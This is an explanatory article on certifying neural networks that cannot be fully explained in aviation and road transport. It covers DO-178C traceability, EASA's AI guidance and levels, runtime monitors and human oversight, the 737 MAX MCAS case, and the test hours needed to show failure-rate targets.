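# Deep learning that cannot be fully explained in aviation and transport, and the safeguards used in the meantime

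## Why safety approval relies on traceable decisions

In deep learning, engineers train a large mathematical function, called a neural network, on examples instead of writing rules for it to follow. Aircraft manufacturers, railway suppliers and car companies want to use it for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as finding a runway in a camera image or predicting where a cyclist will go next. Neural networks often do these tasks well, but their developers usually cannot explain a particular output in a way that another person could check.

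Deep learning that cannot be fully explained is hard to approve because safety approval in aviation has long relied on traceability, a documented link from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give a person understandable, relevant and reliable information about how a system reached its output. An explainability gap exists when approval or safe use requires a fuller explanation than anyone can give. Regulators and developers work around the gap by keeping a pilot or driver in charge, adding monitors and backups, and relying on test results and failure rates. Airborne software is the clearest example of what traceability provides when it works, which helps in judging these substitutes.

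### Severity first, then rigour

Approval of an aircraft system starts from the harm its failure could cause. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures into five classes and sets an acceptable frequency for each. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has five matching grades of rigour, called development assurance levels, or DALs (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022).

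| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Acceptable average frequency per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
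| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

A frequency of 10⁻⁹ means one failure in a billion flight hours. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, be enough to cause a catastrophic failure.

Engineers can estimate such frequencies for a pump or a relay because parts wear out at recorded rates. A programming mistake, however, is present in every copy of the program and produces the same fault whenever the triggering conditions occur. No test programme could run for the billions of hours needed to show directly that this will never happen. Applicants therefore use development assurance, a controlled process of requirements, design, review and testing meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The worse the possible failure,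 the more of this work the applicant must do, as set by the DAL.

### One warning, from requirement to test

An aircraft might need a warning that sounds when it descends below 500 feet with its landing gear still up. Under DO-178C, the developer first writes this down as a high-level requirement. A low-level requirement then specifies which altimeter supplies the height, which switch indicates the gear position, and which values the program compares. A programmer turns this into code, roughly *if height is below 500 and gear is up, sound the warning*. The developer records links in both directions so that a reviewer can trace the requirement to its code and any line of code back to the requirement behind it.

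Engineers also derive the tests from the requirement. At 450 feet with the gear up, the warning must sound. At 550 feet with the gear up, or at 450 feet with the gear down, it must stay silent. Reviewers check that every requirement has its tests, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. DO-178C defines several measures for this. Statement coverage requires every instruction to run, which the first test alone achieves. Decision coverage requires the *if* to come out both true and false. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The three tests together provide this evidence, because the 550-foot test differs from the first only in height and the gear-down test differs from the first only in gear position.

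The measurement also helps developers find unintended functions, meaning behaviour that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer left in a line that mutes the warning during bench testing. No requirement mentions muting, so tests based on the requirements never run the line, and the coverage report shows the gap. Someone must then remove the line or justify it. Developers also have to examine how the program handles bad inputs. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions engineers evaluate.

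If the warning sounds at the wrong moment, an engineer can read the condition that triggers it, look up the recorded height and landing gear position, and find the faulty step, so the warning needs no separate explanation.

### What training puts in place of rules

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, a node, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. With one common choice of function, a node with inputs *x₁*, *x₂* and so on computes

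output = max(0, *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *b*).

A deep network has many layers of nodes, each layer feeding the next. In a runway detector, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and the last might give the coordinates of the runway's corners. There may be millions of weights between them.

Nobody chooses those weights by hand. In supervised learning, the kind that matters most here, people first collect images and label each with the right answer. The weights start out at arbitrary values, so the first outputs are useless. A cost function *C* measures how far each output lies from its label. The training algorithm then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the cost, and moves the weight a small step the helpful way:

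new *w* = old *w* − η × (∂*C*/∂*w*),

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. Developers keep back a validation set of images for tuning choices such as η, and a test set for measuring the finished network. Then they freeze the weights. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only networks frozen before approval; one that went on adjusting itself in flight would no longer be the thing the authority had examined.

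### Where the method stops working

The first problem with approving the runway detector the way the gear warning was approved is that "detect the runway" is an incomplete requirement. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out that no text or conventional model can define every way a runway may look across weather, light and sensor quirks. Developers instead use millions of images and assume that the data will complete the requirement. The data set therefore defines part of the intended function. If the images are wrong or one-sided, so is the specification, and no one can find the error by reading a document.

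Developers can write down the range of conditions the data should represent. This range is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the runway detector, it might give limits for visibility, sun angle and distance from the runway. EASA expects the ODD to cover the limits of these values, how often the values occur, and how they depend on one another. For example, the usable distance may shrink as visibility falls. An ODD can also omit something that matters. If it has no entry for what lies on the runway surface, a snow-covered runway on a clear day falls within every stated limit, even though the training images may include nothing like it. EASA calls such a case a novelty.

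The link between requirement and code also breaks. The code that a programmer writes to run the network is a short program that multiplies and adds, and it would look much the same if the network recognised cats. The values of the weights make the network a runway detector. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match those values to particular functions, which means that DO-178C's traceability objectives can't be met. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) uses milder language, describing the mapping from lines of code to requirements as "not straightforward", but it also identifies a gap in the certification process. Treating the weights as a configuration table, which DO-178C allows for, doesn't help because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the table's contents.

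Code coverage can still be measured for a network, but the result means very little, because the code has almost no branches and practically every image passes through the same instructions. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100 per cent code coverage. Full coverage would have exposed the stray muting line in the gear warning, but a network's unwanted behaviour is not located in any single line. EASA's first AI roadmap (2020) describes an image classifier that told wolves from dogs fairly accurately by using the snow in the background. Every instruction in it could have run exactly as written, and only an analysis of the image features behind its answers could reveal the mistake.

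EASA warns that a network's output can also vary when its input changes by an amount too small for a person to notice. Engineers would like the network to be stable, meaning that if two inputs *x* and *x′* differ by less than some small amount δ, the outputs *f(x)* and *f(x′)* differ by less than some small amount ε. The gear warning violates this condition too, since it switches from silence to alarm between 501 and 499 feet. But an engineer chose where to put that jump, recorded it and tested both sides of it, whereas the jumps in a network are a by-product of training.

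More testing supplies evidence, provided the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, NASA researcher Guillaume Brat describes how easily this condition can fail. His group's images came from video, in which frames taken moments apart are nearly identical. If one goes into the training set and its neighbour into the test set, the network scores well on what is almost a repeat. The group therefore separated training and test images in time by cutting the video into blocks and discarding frames at the edges. Generalisation, or how well a trained model performs on inputs it did not see in training, is a harder problem. Standard methods assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Brat thinks this assumption breeds overconfidence for runway images, and his group instead built test sets progressively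 less like the training set to see where performance fell.

Approval is still possible at some levels despite these problems. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can meet all of DO-178C's objectives at DAL D, where a failure would have only minor effects. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at DAL D, so the missing links don't breach the standard. The argument holds, but only because the requirements are looser at DAL D, and every problem above still applies at DAL A. EASA accordingly said in its 2024 paper that it would initially accept no supervised-learning components at DAL A or B.

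European rules require, roughly, that a system safely perform its intended function in all foreseeable conditions, and Vidot and colleagues see no reason to rewrite them for networks trained before flight. But there is no agreed way to show that these networks comply. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), was aiming to publish a machine-learning standard, ED-324, in June 2026. That date passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

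### Deterministic and still surprising

A neural network with fixed weights is deterministic because identical inputs, such as the same image processed twice, give identical outputs. The common complaint that neural networks are "non-deterministic" therefore does not apply to such a network, although EUROCAE itself describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

A system is predictable if a person can forecast its output before running it. Anyone can do this for the gear warning, but even a network's developers often can't do it for a new runway image, because the output depends on how that image relates to everything in the training set. EASA's roadmap distinguishes predictability from determinism, and recommends the term "unpredictability" where people tend to say "non-determinism". The distinction affects the remedy, because repeating a test would expose a non-deterministic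 system but wouldn't show how a deterministic one will handle a new input.

Explainability concerns how a system reached an output it has already produced. Robustness, as EASA defines it, is a system's ability to maintain its performance under all foreseeable conditions. A system can have either one without the other. The gear warning is fully explainable, but if the altimeter reads too high, the warning will stay silent when it should sound. A good explanation therefore doesn't prove that a system is safe. A network might also find runways reliably in tests with rain, glare and haze, even though nobody can say which features of the image it depends on.

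### Who needs an explanation

EASA names four groups of people who need explanations at different times. Developers want to find errors and biases, and to learn where in the range of inputs the network performs badly. The authority's certification staff need reasons to trust the developers' evidence. Both groups can spend weeks on the question and can use technical detail about the network's internal workings.

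Pilots and air traffic controllers can't spend long studying an explanation. They need it in time to act, in terms that fit their job, and it should help them anticipate what the system will do and decide whether to follow it. A map of the pixels that influenced the system's output might help a developer but be useless to a crew on final approach. Safety investigators and maintenance staff have more time after an incident, but they depend on what the aircraft recorded.

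An explanation can also be clear but false. Vidot and colleagues draw on principles that require an explanation to suit its audience and to reflect how the algorithm actually produced the output. Under these principles, the system should also offer no explanation for an input it was not designed to handle. A pilot who gets a plausible but inaccurate explanation may be worse off than one who gets none, because a false explanation can lead the pilot to trust the system without good reason.

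### Who is driving

For road vehicles, SAE International's standard J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0, where the system gives at most warnings or momentary help, to Level 5, where it can drive anywhere a person could. EASA adapted its definition of the ODD from J3016, but its AI levels, which run from assistance to advanced automation, are a separate scheme. Most of the argument about cars concerns SAE Levels 2 and 4.

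At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. They must watch the road throughout and step in at once when the system gets something wrong, whether or not it gives a warning. Level 2 is driver assistance, however long the car goes without needing help. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD) and must also handle its own failures there, for example by pulling over and stopping. Nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over, and the vehicle may be empty.

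The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how good a system is, so a Level 2 system may contain a better network than a Level 4 one. Level 2 relies on a person to notice a mistake they could not have predicted and correct it within seconds. For aviation, EASA (2026) cautions that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and its questions for authorities include whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. At Level 4, no driver is there to correct the network's mistakes, so the evidence that it will operate safely has to exist before the vehicle sets off.

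## EASA's proposals for systems that cannot be fully explained

In its first AI roadmap, published in February 2020, EASA proposed two ways to narrow the explainability gap. Learning assurance, its counterpart to development assurance, relies mainly on evidence about data, training and measured performance. Explainability research tries to recover the reasons behind an output. EASA anticipated that the "AI black box" may "not always be opened to a sufficient extent", so it also proposed AI safety risk mitigation, which means limiting the harm from a system whose workings stay hidden.

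EASA also suggested that the three could be traded off against each other. How much of each an applicant needed would depend on the kind of application, how bad a failure could be, and how relevant the mitigations were. A network with a very good backup might therefore need less explanation. That is reasonable if the backup works, so most of the safety case then depends on the mitigation.

### Five ways to contain an unexplained network

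EASA listed its remedies in a few lines and without cockpit examples. The runway detector from the previous section can supply them.

The oldest remedy is human oversight. EASA wrote of a human "in command" or "in the loop" and conceded that the definitions needed more discussion. In the EU ethics guidelines it drew on, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision, while a human in command oversees the whole activity and decides whether to use the system at all. A captain in the loop would confirm each runway the detector finds before the autopilot follows it. A captain in command might decide before the descent that the evening is too hazy for the detector and leave it off. In either role, the captain needs an independent way to locate the runway, such as looking out of the window on a clear day. In fog at an airfield with no radio guidance, the captain has nothing to check the detector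 against.

A runtime monitor with a conventional backup doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Suppose the airport has an instrument landing system, which guides aircraft down a radio beam. A short program compares the detector's estimate of the aircraft's position with the position given by the beam. If the two differ by more than a set distance for more than a second, the program disconnects the detector and the autopilot follows the beam. Engineers can write requirements for that program, trace them and test them as usual, so DO-178C still works for the part that decides which source the autopilot follows. Engineers also have to choose the distance. If it is too small, the monitor will often reject good estimates, and if it is too large, the monitor will accept bad ones.

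The difficulty is where such a backup exists. An airline would most like a camera-based detector at airports that have no radio beam, and there the monitor has nothing to compare. Interest in backups persists partly because proving a network correct directly is so hard. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which presents a backup of this kind as a route to certification, cites a comparison of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and scalable. (ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network examined later, has a worked backup design.)

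Rule-based limits take less work, because the developer leaves the network unchanged and adds fixed rules around it. For example, one rule could reject any detection that implies a runway 10 metres wide when the airport database gives 45, and another could refuse any steering command that would bank the aircraft beyond 30 degrees. Each rule is as traceable as the landing gear warning, but these rules catch only absurd answers. If the detector picks out a neighbouring parallel runway of the same width, its answer passes both checks.

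EASA's fourth idea was to have an independent AI monitor the first one. A second network, trained on different images, might flag a snow-covered runway as unlike its training data, though this network could not be fully explained either. The benefit depends on how independent the two networks' errors are. If each network misses one runway in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same runway once in a million. If half of each network's misses have a shared cause, such as snow that neither developer photographed, both will miss the same runway about once in 2,000, so adding the second network little more than halves the rate of missed runways.

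EASA's last remedy, which it placed "in a wider horizon", was to license an AI roughly as authorities license people. Examiners don't trace a pilot's decisions to requirements. They watch the pilot fly, restrict the licence to certain aircraft and conditions, and test again at intervals. A detector might likewise pass a set of simulated approaches and be licensed for daylight only, with night and rain added later. EASA pointed to earlier work, including a 2015 NASA report on adaptive systems, but didn't develop the idea. An examiner can infer less from testing a network than from testing a pilot. A pilot who handles one engine fire well will probably handle another well, because people who understand a procedure tend to apply it to similar cases. A network's success on one image is much weaker evidence about the next, because its output can change sharply between images that look alike to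 a person.

### A timetable in which the pilot leaves

Only the first of the five remedies needs a crew, and the roadmap's timetable reduced the crew's role over time. EASA gave three steps for commercial air transport: crew assistance from 2022 to 2025, collaboration between human and machine from 2025 to 2030, and autonomous flight from 2035 onwards. It took these dates from industry plans rather than setting them as targets. A safety argument that relies on pilots in the first step needs a different basis by the last.

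| Milestone | Expected in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for assistance to crews | 2021 | EASA published it in December 2021 |
| Guidance for human-machine collaboration | 2022 | Draft in February 2023, published in March 2024 |
| Guidance for more autonomous systems | 2024 | Draft in June 2026 |
| Final guidance for assistance and collaboration | 2026 | Draft rules in November 2025; responses to comments still pending in September 2026 |
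| Single-pilot airline flights | 2030 | In 2025 EASA could not establish that even a single pilot in cruise would be as safe as two |
| Autonomous airliners | 2035 or later | Covered by a draft concept paper, not yet by draft rules |

The first guidance arrived on time, but later guidance slipped by up to two years. The use of AI in aircraft has progressed even more slowly. At EASA's 2025 conference, Boeing presented an investigation of automatic taxiing, and the Lufthansa Group presented one of a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model (EASA, 2025). A year later, EASA picked ten finalists from 50 AI systems submitted to a competition. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes three of them. FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information and compare options. Kairós stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".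 The other two work on the ground, analysing safety reports and helping engineers with certification paperwork. PilotEye, the traffic detector discussed later, also belongs to the first step. In 2026 the industry was still largely at the stage that the roadmap had scheduled to end in 2025.

### How the guidance grew

EASA publishes concept papers that show applicants what it is likely to ask for before any rule exists. Issue 01, from December 2021, covered only systems that assist humans, and EASA described it as a baseline to refine for higher levels of automation.

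In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (May 2023), EASA reported that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design feature that existing rules don't cover. It also widened its definition of AI. The 2020 roadmap had concentrated on machine learning, but some applicants were finding aviation's safety standards so hard to meet with learned models that they had gone back to knowledge-based AI, which draws its conclusions from an explicit store of facts and logic.

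In 2020, EASA's framework had four building blocks: trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and mitigation. Roadmap 2.0 also replaced explainability with "human factors for AI", and EASA divided the work on explanations between that block and the assurance block.

Issue 02 followed in March 2024 and extended its coverage to systems that act on their own decisions under human oversight. Its cockpit examples include visual landing guidance and radio frequency suggestions (AIN, 2024). Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* describes another scenario, in which the crew monitors the system and can override or disconnect it. Mitigation takes up about two of the 283 pages in EASA's Issue 02. After doing the rest of the work, the applicant judges whether learning assurance and explainability have covered the risk or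 whether the system needs a further layer of protection, which leaves a great deal to judgement when the system cannot be fully explained.

### Levels of authority

EASA's levels describe how much authority passes from a person to the AI. The 2020 roadmap had three levels, and EASA has since added Level 0 and redefined the sub-levels. The broad levels below follow EASA's 2026 conference paper. The current sub-levels follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the opening chapters of proposed Issue 03. The last column applies the levels to the runway detector.

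| Level | 2020 version | Current version | A runway detector at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded images in the background |
| 1 | Assistance to a human | Sharpens what a person perceives (1A) or helps them choose (1B); the person decides | Outlines the runway on a display (1A) or suggests abandoning the landing (1B) |
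| 2 | Human performs and machine monitors (2A), or machine performs and human monitors (2B) | Decides and acts under human oversight, towards the user's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Steers towards the runway the pilot chose (2A) or works out a diversion with the pilot and takes on part of it (2B) |
| 3 | Machine performs with no human intervention in operation | Has full authority, with a remote human who steps in when alerted (3A) or with none (3B) | Lands while someone on the ground is on call (3A) or with nobody on call (3B) |

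In the 2020 version, Level 2B meant that the machine flew and the pilot supervised. The current wording describes them as a team. A pilot who shares a goal with the system and talks to it should notice more than one who only watches, but still has to catch the system's mistakes and override it.

EASA sets a system's assurance level separately from its AI level, because a system at a low AI level may not be low risk. At Level 1A, the pilot makes every decision, but if the system outlines the runway in the wrong place, a pilot coming out of low cloud may steer toward the outline.

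### Two kinds of explanation

EASA now divides explainability into two types, according to who the explanation is for. Development explainability is for developers, certification staff and investigators. Operational explainability is for users of the system, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* summarises it as giving them the right information, at the right level of detail, at the right moment.

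For the runway detector, a developer might want to know which parts of thousands of images affected the network's output, and whether the network was relying on runway markings or on the grass beside them. An investigator needs the image from the day of the accident, the network's output and the exact version of the weights, so the aircraft must record all three. EASA listed better data recorders as a need in 2020. The pilot perhaps needs only a one-line message, such as "runway position uncertain, glare".

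The split makes the problem more manageable, because a system can be useful to a pilot without being transparent to its developer. It also creates a risk, because the message about glare is itself an output, and someone has to show that it appears when glare is degrading the detector and stays off otherwise. Developers who can't say what the network responds to will struggle to verify this. They can usefully test how often the warning coincides with errors, but that would only help the pilot judge when the detector is unreliable, not why.

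### What proposed Issue 03 would change

EASA released proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI. It also says the human may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". The announcement confirms that much of the account in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The details below come from that essay, which is based only on the foreword and introduction of the 239-page draft.

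According to the essay, mitigation now means managing the dangers of advanced automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. In 2020 it meant dealing with systems that could not be fully explained, whatever their level. The two problems overlap, but a Level 1 detector can be as opaque as a Level 3 one. EASA's summary for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 suggests the same change. It groups the framework into assurance, explainability, human oversight and ethics, with no separate heading for mitigation, and puts override and recovery under human oversight. If the final text keeps this arrangement, systems at Levels 1 and 2 will depend even more on the crew, since the crew is what separates those levels from Level 3.

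A second change concerns traceability. The essay reports that EASA uses a "proxy" for the missing link between requirement and behaviour. It consists of the operational domain, which sets the conditions for the whole system, and the more detailed ODD for its AI part. The applicant would show that an output arose within conditions the system was built and tested for, instead of pointing to the rule that produced it, as an engineer once could.

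The proxy is only as good as the coverage of those conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence of no safety gaps inside the ODD, and suggests dividing it into small cells and checking how much data falls in each. If each of *n* conditions is split into *k* ranges, the number of cells is

*N* = *kⁿ*.

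If visibility, sun angle and distance are each split into ten ranges, there are 1,000 combinations, and a developer could collect images for all of them. Adding rain, time of day, runway colour, surface, slope, camera temperature and surrounding terrain, split the same way, brings the total to ten billion. Many of those combinations never occur, but someone has to show which ones. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to get from assumptions about the whole operation to an operational design domain (ODD) and then to a particular network, and on how to keep those steps traceable.

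Even perfect coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) would explain less than traceability did. Linking a requirement to code shows why a gear warning sounded, whereas the ODD shows only that a detector was working in familiar conditions when it picked the wrong runway. That helps an authority decide where to allow the system, but it is much less useful to an investigator trying to stop the error from happening again.

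For Level 3, the essay describes two substitutes for a pilot in the cockpit. Under remote oversight, a person elsewhere steps in when the system raises an alert, so nobody corrects a confident mistake that doesn't trigger one. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human overseer. This system looks much like the monitors EASA listed in 2020, except that it replaces a pilot instead of backing one up. It may well be more dependable than a tired person if it is conventional software with a traceable specification, but if it needs its own neural network to interpret the scene, it has the same explainability gap as the system it oversees.

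The last new proposal in the essay is to give credit for a "net safety benefit". Approval has traditionally depended on how much harm a failure could do, with no allowance for accidents that a system prevents. If an applicant demonstrated that an AI makes operations safer overall, EASA would let the applicant reduce the AI's assurance level by one step. A dedicated board would decide whether to allow the reduction, which could not go below a minimum level and would never apply to the most catastrophic failures.

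There is a good case for this, because an imperfect traffic detector may prevent collisions with aircraft that pilots would otherwise miss, and keeping it out of cockpits does not make anyone safer. But a move from DAL C to D would matter a lot for a neural network, which can already meet DO-178C's looser objectives at D. If the floor allowed that move, the credit would waive the evidence that a network can't supply. The benefit would then need to be established very firmly before the system had much of a record in service. The essay mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights without controlling anything, as a way to gather data. These can show how often the detector is right, but not how pilots will behave once they have come to rely on it.

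### Draft rules and the AI Act

A concept paper is not legally binding, so EASA turns its ideas into rules through a formal task, RMT.0742. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for that task, sets out four pieces of work: a general framework, guidance on complying with it, adaptations for the fields named in the EU's AI Act, and adaptations for other fields such as airports. It lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend and uses Issue 02 as its basis.

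EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that should maintain the current level of safety. AVweb reports that it covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to individual fields of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported in *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* that it was planned for 2026, but it had not appeared as of September. EASA therefore has no final rules yet for any level, and it has not drafted any for Level 3.

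The AI Act, in force since August 2024, underlies this work. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Most of the Act's duties, including those in Article 14, don't apply directly to aircraft systems. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

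Article 14 is hard to meet with an opaque network, because nobody can correctly interpret an output without some idea of what it depends on. EASA's move to operational explainability is one way to meet it. Slides from November 2025 show EASA moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to human factors, where designers would have to address it through displays, alerts and training.

Delegated oversight fits Article 14 less well. According to the essay, EASA designed it to meet the Article's requirement for human oversight, but the Article refers to oversight by natural persons, and a program that imitates an attentive human isn't one. EASA could answer that people designed the overseer, set its limits and can ground the fleet, and that the phrase "take into account" leaves room for this. A strict reader would reply that nobody could then stop an individual aircraft that is going wrong.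 Proposed Issue 03 doesn't have to settle the matter, but binding rules for Level 3B would have to.

### Whether pilots can do what the argument needs

Until then, the safeguard is mostly the crew. EASA warned in 2026 that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. It said that for the role to work, people need training, clear responsibility, alerts, and the means to override and recover. It also warned that people may trust a system too much or too little.

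A pilot has little time to respond if a runway detector fails late in an approach. An airliner on a normal approach descends at about 700 feet a minute, or nearly 12 feet a second, so at 200 feet it is about 17 seconds from the ground. In that time the pilot has to notice the problem, work out that the detector is at fault, and act, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. The aircraft descends less than 50 feet if the pilot takes four seconds, but almost 120 feet if the pilot takes ten.

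The figures of four and ten seconds come from the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it read only one sensor at a time. In both accidents that sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

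Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract the resulting movement, and had therefore classed the failure as "major" in normal flight. This assumption lowered the standard that MCAS had to meet, because a major failure is allowed to be 10,000 times more likely than a catastrophic one. A catastrophic classification would also have ruled out reliance on a single sensor.

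A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and found the outcome catastrophic. The Safety Board also criticized Boeing's tests for simulating the unwanted nose-down movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real flights, the same fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out which of several problems was the important one.

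Engineers could inspect every line of MCAS and explain afterwards exactly what it had done, so the case is not evidence that neural networks are dangerous. In EASA's terms, MCAS had complete development explainability but almost no operational explainability, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Its designers misjudged how pilots would respond even though they knew every rule the system followed, and designers have less to go on with a network whose errors they can't predict. A test of whether pilots can serve as a safeguard has to include ordinary pilots, unexpected failures and all the alarms that would go off at once.

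Manufacturers had proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. In 2025 EASA published research concluding that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the grogginess of a colleague woken to help, and the loss of a second person to catch mistakes. EASA then examined whether "smart cockpits" with more advanced technology could make these operations as safe as two-pilot flight.

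The industry's plan for single-pilot airliners depends on AI taking over some of the second pilot's work, but the case for approving that AI at Levels 1 and 2 depends on pilots checking it. Without a second pilot, the remaining pilot would have to fly and supervise the AI without a colleague's cross-check, while the AI's share of the work grows. The plan can still succeed, but the AI would need evidence that doesn't depend on the crew checking it.

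The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, wants to stop well before that. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority" and cautions against rules that could be read as granting AI operational authority. Taken literally, this would permit Level 1 and rule out Level 2, where the system acts on its own decisions. The association has an interest in pilots' jobs, and its principle is stricter than current practice, since Airbus airliners already refuse some control inputs that would stall the aircraft. The better reason to draw the line at AI is that engineers can't yet state exactly when a deep network will step in, as they can for the Airbus protection, so pilots can't learn when to expect it.

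Giving the pilot sole authority to decide is not enough to solve the problem either. A pilot who sees only the network's recommendation and has five seconds to decide will usually accept it. Research on vigilance, discussed alongside the 2018 Uber crash, suggests that this becomes more likely after the system has behaved correctly for a long time.

### What aviation professionals accept

EASA also surveyed aviation professionals across Europe about eight hypothetical uses of AI, asking how comfortable they were with each, how far they trusted it and whether they would accept it. In the results, published in September 2025, average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario. Their main concerns were the limits of AI performance, privacy, accountability and safety, and a strong majority wanted robust supervision by EASA and national authorities.

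EASA interpreted the average as "cautious optimism", though on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4, it could also be called lukewarm. The average also hides differences that matter for regulation, because someone may accept an AI that sorts maintenance records but refuse one that lands the aircraft. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people who say they distrust a system may still rely on it after many uneventful flights. EASA planned a public survey for 2026 with five scenarios, to compare passengers' views with those of professionals. According to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026), one question is whether people think operators must be able to intervene at any moment.

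The professionals feared that people would lose knowledge and ability as AI took over their tasks, a concern central to EASA's approach. A pilot who has landed by hand every week can take over from a failed runway detector at 200 feet. After several years of relying on the detector, the same pilot still has the authority and the button to override it, but has had less practice at landing by hand. The human safeguard would therefore have to be assessed when the system enters service and again as crews' skills change.

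## How much testing a failure-rate target requires

If crews cannot be relied on to catch a network's mistakes, the safety case has to rest more on the network's own record. One proposal is to accept a network once it has worked well for long enough, without requiring an explanation of its outputs. The time required depends on the failure-rate target, which is the maximum acceptable frequency of failure.

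### The length of a clean test

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is

P(no failure) = *e*^(−λ*n*).

The tester sets λ to the highest acceptable rate and keeps going until a system that bad would probably have failed. For confidence *C*, the chance that such a system gets through must be no more than 1 − *C*. Setting *e*^(−λ*n*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

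*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/λ.

For 95 per cent confidence, the system must run without failure for about three times the average interval between failures that the target allows, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The table applies this to the aviation targets.

| Target per flight hour | Severity of failure | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 copies running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 | 30 hours |
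| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

These are minimum figures. If one failure occurs, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. The test conditions must also occur in the same proportions as in service, and someone must notice every failure. Running 100 copies helps only if they meet different conditions, because identical copies fail on the same images. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts tests as evidence only for the version tested, so a developer who retrains the network after a failure has to start again or argue that the old results still apply.

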